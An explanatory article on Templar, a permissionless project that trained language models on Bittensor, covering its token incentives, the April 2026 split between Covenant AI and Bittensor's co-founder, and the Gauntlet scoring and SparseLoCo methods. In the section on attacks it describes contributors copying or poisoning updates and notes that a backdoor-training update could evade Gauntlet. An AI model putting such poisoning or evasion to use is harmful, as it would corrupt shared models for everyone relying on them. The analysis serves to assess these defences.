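# Templar: Training Large Language Models on Bittensor with Unvetted Contributors

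## Templar, the Bittensor network and the split of April 2026

Templar was a project that trained large language models over the internet on strangers' computers. Anyone could join without approval, and contributors earned cryptocurrency for useful work. Templar finished a 1.2-billion-parameter model in 2025 and the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B in early 2026. In April 2026 its operator, Covenant AI, left Bittensor, the blockchain where Templar ran, and Bittensor's co-founder replaced Templar there with a different project.

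Most language models are trained in data centres where one company controls every machine. A few groups had already trained models across the open internet, but with partners they had picked. *Covenant-72B* (2026), the paper on the larger Templar model, lists two such whitelisted runs, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and the 40-billion-parameter Psyche Consilience. Templar was permissionless, meaning that anyone who registered could take part. It therefore had to deal with both slow connections and untrustworthy contributors, and it relied on a token market to pay for the work.

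### One model, many machines

A language model is a long list of numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and calculates how much a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the error. The list of these results is called the gradient. Each training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

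In data-parallel training, engineers speed up the work by putting identical copies of the model on many machines and feeding each copy different text. Each machine computes its own gradient, the machines average their gradients, and each applies the average, so the copies stay identical. This works well inside a data centre, where the links between machines are very fast.

Sending full gradients over an ordinary internet connection is far too slow to be practical. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so a 72-billion-parameter model's gradient takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Uploading that takes 3.2 hours at 100 megabits a second, or 19 minutes on a good office connection at a gigabit a second. Training on a trillion tokens, at four million per step, takes 250,000 steps, so the uploads alone would take about ninety years on the slower connection.

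The solution is to exchange small updates infrequently. Each peer (one contributor to a run, who may own one GPU or many) starts from the shared model, trains alone for a number of steps, then subtracts the new parameters from the old ones to get a pseudo-gradient. This combines the effect of many steps instead of giving the slope at one point, but the peers can average it and apply it much as they would a gradient. They can also compress it heavily before sending. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and compression discards detail. SparseLoCo, the method Templar used for its 72B run, was an attempt to limit both problems.

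Joining took few steps. According to *Checkpoint-One*, Covenant AI's progress report on the 72B run, a peer opened a cloud storage bucket, posted its location and a read key on the blockchain, and uploaded pseudo-gradients to the bucket for everyone to fetch. But Covenant AI told would-be participants that to be competitive they needed at least eight B200s, which are expensive Nvidia data-centre GPUs, or the equivalent. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) is therefore misleading, at least about the GPUs, when it describes a model trained on "commodity GPUs and ordinary home internet connections".

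### How Bittensor pays for work

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019 to repurpose Bitcoin's mechanics for AI (Fortune, 2025). Bitcoin rewards people whose computers secure transactions, while Bittensor issues its own token, TAO, to reward people who supply AI-related work. That work happens off the blockchain in separate markets called subnets, and Templar was Subnet 3. Bittensor's *The network* describes the roles in each subnet: an owner who defines the task and scoring rules, miners (called peers on Templar) who do the task, and validators who score the miners.

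A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, meaning the tokens that it and its backers have committed. Yuma Consensus, the network's formula for combining scores, limits how much a validator can help a friend by scoring them too high. Bittensor's *Emissions* gives an example with three validators who hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake and score the same contributor at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The highest score that about half the stake supports is 0.2, so the formula cuts the first validator's 0.6 to 0.2. Validators can therefore inflate a contributor's pay only if together they hold a majority of the stake.

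Emissions are the new tokens the network hands out. The network issued one TAO every 12 seconds until December 2025, when the first scheduled halving cut the rate to half a TAO every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 TAO a day. Within a subnet, the owner gets 18 percent of the pay by default, the contributors get 41 percent, and the validators and their backers get 41 percent.

Since February 2025, the value of those percentages has depended on a market. Before then, the 64 largest validators decided how much TAO each subnet received. The "dynamic TAO" upgrade gave every subnet its own token and a pool in which anyone could swap that token for TAO. The token's price is the pool's TAO reserve divided by its reserve of subnet tokens. In an example from Bittensor's *Understanding Subnets*, a pool with 1,000 TAO and 16,000 subnet tokens prices one subnet token at 0.0625 TAO. After the upgrade, participants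 earned the subnet's token, while newly created TAO went into the pools. According to the September 2025 edition of Bittensor's *Emission* guide, a subnet's share of the new TAO was its token's price divided by the sum of all subnet tokens' prices.

Suppose that in mid-2025 Templar's token traded at 0.05 TAO and the prices of all subnet tokens added up to 2 TAO. The subnet created one token per block for its participants, or 7,200 a day. Now suppose the token's price halved while every other price stayed the same.

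| Per day | Token at 0.05 TAO | Token at 0.025 TAO |
|---|---|---|
| Peers' pay (2,952 tokens) | 147.6 TAO | 73.8 TAO |
| Owner's pay (1,296 tokens) | 64.8 TAO | 32.4 TAO |
| New TAO into Templar's pool | 180 TAO | 91 TAO |

The peers in this example have done the same work, and their GPU bill, which is in dollars, has not changed. If the price had doubled instead, their gain would have been just as undeserved. Because peers had to convert TAO into dollars to pay for hardware, they also bore the risk of changes in TAO's own price.

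The rule has changed several times since. According to the August 2026 edition of Bittensor's *Emission* guide, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on flows instead of prices from November 2025 to June 2026. *Tao Flow*, from the data-tracking site Taostats, defines a subnet's flow as the TAO people staked into it minus what they took out, averaged with a half-life of 30 days, with negative values counted as zero. This rule was in force when Covenant AI left. Prices have set the shares again since June 2026. Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* also records a July upgrade that sharply reduces the share of subnets with weak demand, and an October upgrade that lets owners choose how to divide pay, within limits.

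### From Steeves's prototype to Covenant AI

Steeves was involved in Templar before the team that became known for it. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) quotes Steeves, known online as "Const", as saying in April 2026 that he had written its original mechanism himself. Will Squires, whose company Macrocosmos runs three other subnets, said in TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* that Steeves also funded Templar, paid for its first website and hired its first team members. Another subnet owner, known as Fish, said Steeves gave the owner key to Samuel Dare for free. These accounts agree with one another, but they all come from Steeves and people who took his side, and were published after the quarrel by an outlet that serves the Bittensor community.

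Dare's team, at first also called Templar, began with models of one to eight billion parameters. One of these, the 1.2-billion-parameter Templar I, tested Gauntlet, the team's system for scoring and paying peers. The team called it their first successful fully permissionless run. The 72B run began on 12 September 2025. By the first progress report, the organization had become Covenant AI and had three subnets. Templar did pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Basilica, Subnet 39, was a market for renting computing power, which the team was designing with its own training runs in mind. Grail, Subnet 81, was for reinforcement-learning post-training, in which a pretrained model attempts a task many times and is trained further to strengthen whatever led to the better attempts. Together, the three subnets would have covered most of what an AI laboratory does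 to make a model.

The 72B result brought the team wide attention in March 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised it, and TAO rose about 90 percent that month (Unchained, 2026). According to macrozack in *Breaking of the Covenant*, a community newsletter, the total value of Subnet 3's tokens, including those not yet issued, rose from $20 million to $100 million. But in TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, the team said that token prices and the cost of B200s had left peers little room to optimize, that performance had stopped improving compared with the earlier, smaller runs, and that it was redesigning the incentives.

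### The split

On the evening of 9 April 2026, Dare announced on X that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor. Dare wrote that the network's promise that no single entity controls it "is a lie" and called its governance "decentralization theatre." The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) lists four things Dare accused Steeves of doing to Covenant AI: suspending emissions to its subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own community channels, deprecating its subnet infrastructure without consultation, and pressuring it with large, visible token sales timed to coincide with disputes. Steeves answered each accusation the next day.

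The accusation that Steeves suspended emissions is the most serious, because it would mean that one person could cut off a team he had fallen out with. Steeves wrote, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions" (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's subnet tokens because all three subnets were idle and their code was set to "burn", or withhold, nearly all of the contributors' share of pay. He said the sale affected emissions in the same way anyone's sale would.

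That defence is coherent under the flow rule, and such a sale could have a drastic effect. With a 30-day half-life, one day's flow makes up about 2.3 percent of the average. If a subnet had an average inflow of 100 TAO a day, a net outflow of 5,000 TAO in one day would push the average below zero, and the subnet would receive no new TAO until the average recovered. Anyone with a large enough holding could do this. The sale would stop new TAO from going into the pool, but the owner and the others would still earn newly created subnet tokens, which would be worth less. Unchained wrote that the suspension eliminated the team's income, but a sale could not do that under the documented rules. If Steeves had instead used a privileged command, it would have left a publicly visible transaction on the blockchain, and neither The Block nor TAO Daily reports one.

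The two men disagree less about whether Steeves sold tokens than about how to describe the sales. Steeves said they were "not large" and came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. Fish put them at roughly 5 percent of Steeves's token holdings. These percentages are of different totals, so both could be right. Blockchain records can show how much Steeves sold and when, but not whether he meant the sales as a threat. Even if he didn't, a sale by the network's co-founder would alarm other holders.

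The evidence for the two remaining charges is mostly each side's own statements, since the charges concern a Discord server and not the blockchain. Steeves conceded part of the moderation charge, saying he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism, and had later restored the ability. He denied removing Dare's moderator role. On the charge about deprecated infrastructure, he wrote that he was not sure what it meant, and that Dare had deprecated the team's channel himself.

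That reply did not address Dare's broader charge that Steeves effectively controls Bittensor, which Bittensor's own documentation gives considerable support. Bittensor's *Governance* explains that upgrades and other privileged operations run through the "Triumvirate," three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and that there is no on-chain voting. A system with wider representation existed only as a design in mid-2026. Control is therefore concentrated, but it is harder to establish that one man holds it. A site called Tao Papers, which appeared on the day Dare left, claimed that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two signers signed within minutes. The signatures and their times are on record, but who was behind a given machine is an inference, and the other two could have signed quickly either because they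 had discussed the upgrades beforehand or because they did as they were told.

On 25 May 2026 Steeves, who writes code under the name unconst (2026), submitted a change so that only the Triumvirate could operate a switch that turns off the flow of new TAO into a chosen subnet's pool. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, from the same month, describes emission switches as still to come, so this one probably did not exist in April and does not contradict Steeves's denial about emissions then. Bittensor's *set-subnet-emission-enabled* confirms that the switch exists now. The Triumvirate's three keyholders can now openly do something close to what Dare accused one of them of doing, at least on the pool side.

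Dare's own conduct drew at least as much anger. Within hours of the announcement, according to TAO Daily, he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, then roughly $10 million, in two main transactions of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026) reports that Covenant AI sold 37,000 TAO on the open market, but this looks like a mistake, because TAO Daily describes a wallet that still held about 37,213 TAO after the subnet tokens had been sold. Swapping subnet tokens for TAO drains the subnets' pools, so the loss fell first on those who still held the tokens, including peers and validators who had earned them by working for Templar. The transactions are recorded on the blockchain, but the link between the wallet and Dare came from community members. Many of them called the sale a "rug pull," crypto slang for founders cashing out and abandoning their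 investors. A founder who had sincerely lost faith in the network would also have had reason to sell, but not obviously before the people who had trusted him could react.

TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, rose to $294, and later fell to around $262, 22 percent below its initial price. TAO Daily cited estimates that subnet tokens lost more than $300 million in combined value.

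### Teutonic, and Covenant AI since

By 13 April, Steeves had a replacement called Teutonic running on Subnet 3. It began with a model of 0.9 billion parameters and a stated goal of reaching a trillion. Dare still held the subnet's owner key then, and Steeves told people not to buy the token until that was resolved. On the night of the exit, Steeves had also promised to tie subnet ownership to tokens that the subnet's team locks up for the long term, so that investors would see a departure coming. The July 2026 upgrade included a version of this.

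Unlike Templar, Teutonic does not pool updates. A contributor downloads the current model, called the "king," trains it further by any method they like, and submits the result as a challenger. If the challenger predicts a set of test text better than the king does, it becomes the new king. In the April 2026 version, the king's trainer collected all of the subnet's emissions. Templar prescribed far more of the training process, but Steeves overstated this when he complained that it "forced everyone onto the same hardware" and left little to optimize. Covenant AI accepted equivalent hardware and described peers speeding up their own code.

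This design mostly removes the bandwidth problem, because nobody has to exchange updates during training. But it also loses the main attraction of Templar's approach, which was that it combined many peers' machines into one large computer. Each Teutonic challenger has to be trained with whatever computing power its own maker can get, and the work put into a losing challenger adds nothing to the shared model.

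The first full competition ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. The model's page, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, reports 2,163 duels and 203 changes of king, so about nine challengers in ten failed. In each duel, both models read the same sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the evaluator computes the difference in their error on each sequence. It then resamples those differences 10,000 times to get a cautious lower estimate of the challenger's average gain. The challenger wins only if that estimate exceeds a set margin. The resulting model has 8.6 billion parameters, despite the "10B" in its name, and averages 62.3 percent over 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6 percent for Covenant-72B, which is more than eight times its size.

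Dendrite Holdings does not name the 12 datasets in the competition's data configuration, say whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions, or give the settings used to produce the scores. Contributors chose their own data, hardware and training time, and the page has no total for the computing power they used. This makes it hard to tell from the comparison with Covenant-72B which training method is better. For instance, a contributor could have trained on the output of a stronger model, and any resulting improvement would have counted in the duels like any other.

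Dare said in the April statement that Covenant AI would continue decentralized training outside Bittensor and announce new projects soon. As of early December 2026, no such announcement seems to have attracted notice, though the team may well be working without publicity.

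## The 1.2-billion-parameter run: paying strangers for useful work

Templar paid peers for pseudo-gradients that nobody had watched them compute. A pseudo-gradient is a file of numbers, and a peer could produce one without training anything. It could download another peer's file and upload it again, fill a file with noise, or register under several names and send the same update from each. Peers had a considerable financial incentive to cheat. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated guide to the subnet, puts the top peers' earnings at up to 28 TAO a day.

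A validator could in principle catch all of this by repeating each peer's computation and comparing the results. But repeating even part of it takes a lot of computing power, and the comparison works only if every peer follows the same procedure exactly. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) wanted peers to be free to improve on the procedure, for instance by processing more text than it required. Their system, Gauntlet, therefore scores an update by its effect on the model, regardless of how the peer produced it. Dare and Steeves also co-wrote the paper.

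### What the peers sent

Peers in the 1.2B run compressed their updates with a method from *DeMo* (2024), by Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma. In each round, a peer slightly shrinks its running total of earlier gradients, then adds a new gradient computed on its own text. It splits this total into chunks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG files also use to compress images. The transform rewrites each chunk as a sum of waves, and the peer sends only the few largest. It subtracts what it sent from the running total, so the rest stays there and may grow large enough to send in a later round.

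Every peer then downloads the updates chosen for that round, scales them all to the same overall size, averages them and reverses the transform. It keeps only the signs of the result, so each parameter moves up or down by the same small amount, the learning rate, no matter how large the average was. This lets a peer that joins late catch up by replaying old updates. At one bit per parameter, the signs for a 1.2-billion-parameter model take up about 150 megabytes a round, far less than the model itself.

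In this run, a pseudo-gradient covered a single training step, so the peers' copies of the model had no time to diverge. But the peers had to exchange files every round, and according to Learn Bittensor a round lasted only 84 seconds, or seven of Bittensor's 12-second blocks.

Peers shared files through cloud storage buckets, so they didn't have to connect directly to one another through firewalls. The storage provider's timestamps showed when each file arrived, and validators ignored files that arrived outside a short window at the end of the round. Lidin and colleagues mention one drawback, which is that the whole run depended on the provider's reliability. Public buckets also made copying easy, since any peer could read a rival's update as soon as it appeared.

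### How Gauntlet scored an update

The main measurement was a trial run. A validator took the current model, with parameters θ, and measured its prediction error, or loss L, on a random sample of text D. It then applied one peer's update Δ and measured again:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

A positive score means the update improved the model. The step size β was a fixed fraction of the learning rate, because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many, and too large a step made the ranking of peers inconsistent. As in the real update, the validator used only the signs of Δ.

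These scores were a poor basis for pay on their own. A peer that did the same thing in two successive rounds could get very different scores, and validators had time to test only five peers a round. The ranking within a round was more reliable, since peers that had processed more text tended to rank higher. Gauntlet therefore treated each round's test as a match between the five peers and used the rankings to calculate each peer's LossRating with *OpenSkill* (Joshy, 2024), a rating system for multiplayer games. OpenSkill estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every match.

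A copied update does just as well in these matches as the original. To catch copying, Gauntlet assigned every peer its own text for each round and compared the update's LossScore on that text with its LossScore on random text. Training on a passage usually helps a model more with that passage than with others. The validator kept a running average of the results, μ:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

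The sign is +1 if the update helped more with the assigned text and −1 if it helped less. γ sets how slowly old results fade. For a peer that trains on its assigned text, μ climbs towards 1. A copier's update came from another peer's text, so the sign is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and μ stays near zero. The same goes for someone who uploads one peer's ordinary update under several names, because each name has different assigned text.

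This test has an obvious gap because it records who won each comparison but not by how much. A copier who blended in a little training on their own assigned text might pass most of the time, using a fraction of the compute that honest work takes. The owner of two names could also train once on both sets of assigned text and upload the same file twice. Lidin and colleagues discuss neither trick.

Gauntlet also had a set of cheap checks that validators could run on many more peers, always including the ones whose updates were currently entering the model. A peer failed if its file was missing, outside the time window or in the wrong format. It also failed if its copy of the model had strayed too far from the validator's. To test this, each peer sent two values from each of the model's tensors, the blocks into which its parameters are grouped. With N values in all and a learning rate of α, the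 validator computed:

SyncScore = (1 / αN) × sum of |validator's value − peer's value|

Every update moves a parameter by α, so dividing the difference between the two models' parameters by α gives a rough count of the updates that separate them. The limit for this score was 3. It undercounts because updates in opposite directions cancel out. If successive signs were as random as coin flips, a peer would have to miss about 15 updates before its score reached 3.

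Each failed check multiplied μ by 0.75, so ten failures in a row would cut it to less than 6 percent of its original value. The team considered synchronization essential because an earlier experimental version of Templar had let the models drift apart somewhat, and validators had struggled to tell whether a difference in loss came from the update or from the mismatch between models.

Finally, the validator multiplied the two running measures and turned the product into a share of the pay:

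PeerScore = μ × LossRating

Share of pay = (PeerScore − lowest PeerScore)² / sum of the same quantity over all peers

The squaring was meant to make someone with ten GPUs run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones. That works only if extra hardware raises the score enough. Ignoring the subtraction, combining two equal peers into one earns more only if it raises the PeerScore by more than about 41 percent, because 1.41 squared is about 2. OpenSkill rates peers by finishing order, not by how much text they process, so doubling the hardware might not raise the score that much. The paper does not measure this.

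### Three peers and their pay

Suppose the network has only an honest peer, a copier and an out-of-sync peer. The copier re-uploads the honest peer's file. The out-of-sync peer does real training, but on a badly outdated copy of the model. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Honest | Copier | Out of sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| LossScore on random text, one round | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
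| LossScore on assigned text, same round | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| LossRating after many rounds | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| μ after many rounds | 0.8 | 0 | 0.14 |
| PeerScore | 24 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Squared, after subtracting the lowest | 576 | 0 | 8 |
| Share of pay | 98.6% | 0% | 1.4% |

The honest peer wins 90 percent of its comparisons between assigned and random text, so its μ settles near 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The copier lost the comparison in the round shown, but over time it wins half, so its μ settles near 0. The out-of-sync peer wins 80 percent, which would give it a μ of 0.6, but it has just failed five sync checks in a row, and each failure multiplies its μ by 0.75, leaving 0.6 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.14. Without those failures, it would have had a PeerScore of 12 and a fifth of the pay.

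The copier gets nothing here only because it has the lowest score. In a larger field, some other peer's μ will fall below zero by chance, and subtracting that negative score raises everyone else's. If a fourth peer had a PeerScore of −6, the copier's squared score would be 36 and the honest peer's 900. The copier would then earn 4 percent as much as the honest peer for no work, which might be profitable if registration was cheap.

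### The run and its results

The run lasted 20,000 rounds and used FineWebEdu, a collection of educational web text. The team gave peers a starter script that processed about 400,000 tokens per round, and made the rounds long enough for a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, to process more. According to Learn Bittensor, about 200 GPUs took part. At 84 seconds a round, the run would have taken at least 19 days. In each round, the updates from the 15 highest-scoring peers were averaged into the model with equal weight.

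Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model, Templar I, with two others of about the same size after the same number of steps. They trained one themselves with AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, using ordinary data-parallel training on 15 workers that each processed 400,000 tokens per step. They took the results for the other from *DeMo*, where they had been published.

| Model | Training text | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
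|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar I | FineWebEdu | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW | FineWebEdu | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo | Dolma | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. HellaSwag involves choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. Templar I and the AdamW model are effectively tied, since PIQA and ARC-Easy have only about 2,000 questions each and differences of half a point could easily be chance. Templar I's lead over the DeMo model probably comes more from the training text than from Gauntlet, because the AdamW model has nearly the same lead.

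The tie with AdamW is harder to interpret because nobody knows how much text the peers processed. If 15 peers each processed 400,000 tokens a round for 20,000 rounds, the total would be 120 billion tokens, the same as for AdamW. Across the estimated range, Templar I used anywhere from a sixth less text than AdamW to two thirds more to reach the same scores. The upper half of the range seems more likely. Learn Bittensor warns that peers running only the starter code lost their places on the subnet, so the top 15 had probably found ways to process more than 400,000 tokens a round.

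Lidin and colleagues offer two explanations for why the loss fell faster than AdamW's in the first half of the run. One is the extra text, and the other is that peers tuned their settings to make the loss drop immediately. Such tuning would be a natural response to LossScore, which rewards the improvement from a single step. But the update that helps most now doesn't necessarily lead to the best model 10,000 rounds later, and the final benchmarks show no advantage over AdamW.

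The token estimate also seems to leave out most of the work. If the 200 GPUs belonged to 200 separate peers, each processing 400,000 tokens a round, they would have processed 1.6 trillion tokens, and the model would have used the updates of 15 peers and discarded those of the other 185. Some people surely ran several GPUs as one peer, so the real waste was probably smaller, but the AdamW baseline discarded nothing. The paper's claim that Templar I was competitive "on a per-iteration basis" is fair, but the number of steps is a poor guide to how much compute each run used.

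Since nobody controlled what the live peers did, the team tested LossRating separately in a simulation with three peers. One processed the default 400,000 tokens a round and another processed 800,000. The third paused for three rounds early on, then continued with an outdated model. Their LossScores fluctuated from round to round, but their ratings soon separated, with the 800,000-token peer on top and the outdated one falling behind. The outdated peer is a useful test because missing three updates would normally leave it under the SyncScore limit of 3, so the rating has to detect a problem that the SyncScore check would miss. Neither unusual peer was trying to cheat, and the paper reports no experiment on the assigned-text comparison, which was Gauntlet's main defence against copying.

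### Attacks, cheating and the people who fixed them

The clearest documented attack came on a Christmas Day, apparently in 2024. According to Learn Bittensor, someone discovered that uploading pseudo-gradients with very large values could disrupt the entire subnet, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. In a plain average, one enormous number swamps all the others. Scaling every update to the same overall size before averaging prevents this, and Lidin and colleagues say that it greatly reduced the damage from faulty or hostile peers without slowing simulated training among honest ones. They give no figures. (The later 72B run scaled updates to their median size instead.)

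Scaling limits the total size of a peer's update but not how it is distributed across the model. A peer could concentrate its whole update on one small part of the model and outweigh the other 14 there, although the sign step would still limit how far any parameter moved in one round. Learn Bittensor puts the share of bad contributions that AI training can tolerate at 5 to 7.5 percent but cites no experiment. If that is right, one hostile peer among the 15 chosen (6.7 percent) would be about the limit.

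Lidin and colleagues concede that a peer could do harm with a single bad update before its score fell, and that Gauntlet might not detect some malicious behaviour. The second risk seems more serious. LossScore measures average error on ordinary text, and an update that trained the model to misbehave after some rare phrase would barely change that average. Gauntlet would pay for such an update if the rest of it was good.

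Laziness was also a problem. Learn Bittensor describes peers that copied from others' buckets, and peers that built up a good score and then switched off their machines. The quick checks penalized peers that went silent, since each missed upload cut μ by a quarter. They would not have caught a peer that kept sending well-formed files after doing very little training. With five full tests a round and 200 peers, each peer would be tested about once every 40 rounds, or every 56 minutes, and could rely on its existing rating in between. The tests came at random times, so peers could not prepare for them.

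The Gauntlet paper doesn't count cases of cheating, so we don't know how common it was. *Covenant-72B* gives the closest available figures, from the later run, in which an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. But the rejected group included both suspected copiers and peers whose work was faulty or weak, and the accepted group included any cheats who weren't caught.

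Dare summed up the early experience in March 2026 as "Don't fight your miners", meaning that the rules should make selfish behaviour useful instead of trying to forbid it. TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF* adds that Gauntlet was supposed to remove human control from the process. In practice the team kept stepping in. During the 72B run, Covenant AI shortened the time peers had for each round after noticing that they had sped up their code, and it revised the reward rules after peers fell out of sync or missed their upload windows. Then, between training runs, it held a contest that paid only the top-ranked peer, about 5 percent of the usual peer pay. The team would withhold even that if it detected an exploit, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*.

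Templar also relied on one validator far more than Bittensor's payment rules would suggest. For simplicity, the validator with the most stake alone published the list of the 15 chosen peers and the checkpoints from which new and restarting peers loaded the model. A peer could ignore the list, but its model would then drift away from the validator's and its score would suffer. That validator could therefore decide whose work entered the model, even without the majority of stake needed to inflate a peer's pay. Lidin and colleagues wrote that later versions could decentralize both jobs. In the 72B run, the top validator still supplied the checkpoints, and Covenant AI reported that validators running out of memory could cause peers to fall out of sync.

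## The 72-billion-parameter run: method, cost of communication and quality

Peers in the 1.2B run exchanged files after every training step. The files for a model sixty times larger would have been too big to exchange that often, so Covenant AI switched from DeMo to SparseLoCo, in which peers exchanged files once every 30 steps.

SparseLoCo is a variation on DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. In DiLoCo, each peer trains alone for many steps, then the peers average their pseudo-gradients and update the shared model by that average plus a momentum term. The momentum term, a fading sum of earlier averages, keeps the model moving in directions common to many rounds. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DiLoCo's inventors trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. But each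 peer still had to send a number for every parameter at each exchange.

### One round of SparseLoCo

All peers start the round with the same parameters θ. Each runs 30 steps of AdamW on its own text, with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, and subtracts the result from the starting point to get its pseudo-gradient:

Δ = θ − θ after 30 local steps

As in DeMo, the peer keeps a buffer, e, of earlier changes it never sent. It shrinks the buffer by 5 percent and adds the new pseudo-gradient:

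b = 0.95e + Δ

It then cuts b into chunks of 4,096 values, keeps the 64 values in each chunk that are furthest from zero, and rounds each of these to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. Whatever it doesn't send, including the rounding error, goes back into the buffer:

sent = Round(Top64(b))

e ← b − sent

Finally, every peer downloads the updates that Gauntlet, the scoring system, has chosen, and computes the same new model:

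θ ← θ − α × average of the chosen updates

The outer learning rate, α, was 1 for most of the run.

Keeping the unsent part is called error feedback. Suppose training changes one parameter by 0.3 every round, and a value in that parameter's chunk has to reach about 1 to be in the top 64. The buffered value grows from 0.3 to 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11, so the peer sends it in the fourth round. The shared model gets most of the change, a few rounds late. If the changes had alternated between +0.3 and −0.3, they would have mostly cancelled in the buffer, and the peer would never have sent them.

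### Why the buffer can replace momentum

In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) found that simply adding this kind of compression to DiLoCo works badly. They suspect that the momentum keeps repeating the few large changes that remain after compression, so that these dominate later updates. SparseLoCo therefore drops the momentum and relies on the buffer to do the same job.

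To see why that might work, suppose each DiLoCo peer kept its own momentum, built only from its own pseudo-gradients. The average of these momenta would equal DiLoCo's shared momentum, because averaging before or after summing gives the same result. SparseLoCo's buffer is also a fading sum of a peer's own pseudo-gradients, except that the peer removes what it sends. Since the peer sends less than 2 percent of the values each round, most of the sum remains.

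Sarfi and colleagues tested this on a 512-million-parameter model. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.760 with momentum and 2.868 without it. When each peer kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of its entries after every round, the loss was 2.761, so the deletion did almost no harm. The peers in that test still sent complete updates, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it for SparseLoCo. A second result also fits the explanation. SparseLoCo gets worse if peers send almost nothing, as one would expect, but also if they send nearly everything, which empties the buffer.

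The next table compares the methods on models of the same size, trained by eight peers on 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo used 15 local steps. The last column is the update size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Values sent | Loss | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total per peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 100% | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
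| DeMo | 0.78% | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| DeMo | 3.12% | 2.86 | 40 MB | 2,445 | 98 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

At its better setting, SparseLoCo nearly matches AdamW while sending almost 900 times less data. Rounding each value to 2 bits gave the same loss as full precision, but rounding to 1 bit raised it to 4.79.

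But the 72B run used a less favourable setting, with up to 20 peers each sending 1.56 percent of the values after 30 local steps. SparseLoCo did less well in the closest experiments, which had 16 peers. At 1.56 percent, its loss was 2.76 with 15 local steps, about level with DiLoCo's 2.77, but with 50 local steps it was 2.92 against DiLoCo's 2.87. AdamW's loss was 2.69. If these results carry over to a model 140 times larger, which they may not, sending such small updates somewhat reduced the 72B model's quality.

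### How long the exchange took

An uncompressed chunk takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. After compression, each of the 64 surviving values takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the chunk, so most of the data peers send is positions. The total is 64 × 14 = 896 bits, which is about 146 times smaller, as *Covenant-72B* reports.

The model's 72.7 billion parameters make 17.8 million chunks, so one peer's update is 15.9 gigabits, or about 2 gigabytes. *Covenant-72B* reports that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round with 20 peers, on connections limited to 110 megabits a second up and 500 down. But by direct calculation, the upload alone would take 145 seconds at those speeds, and downloading the other 19 peers' updates would take about ten minutes. Even with the most compact encoding of the positions, the upload would take 97 seconds and the downloads nearly seven minutes.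 To finish in 70 seconds with the encoding described, a peer would need about 230 megabits a second up and 4.3 gigabits a second down.

The cause of the mismatch is unclear. Sarfi and colleagues describe the 70 seconds as a test measurement on a 70B model, in which the test node never exceeded the two speeds. The team's estimate of efficiency depends on this figure. Peers computed for 20 minutes per round, and 20 minutes out of 21 minutes and 10 seconds is 94.5 percent. If each exchange had taken ten minutes, they would have spent only two thirds of their time computing. While the run was under way, Covenant AI also reported an overhead of 6 percent, which agrees with the shorter time. But the published numbers aren't enough to show that a 500-megabit connection is sufficient for a model of this size.

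### The run and its participants

The run took about 6,190 rounds and used an estimated 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all from DCLM, a filtered collection of web text. The estimate is at least plausible, because multiplying the average number of accepted peers by the standard amount of text per round gives 1.23 trillion before any correction for failed uploads.

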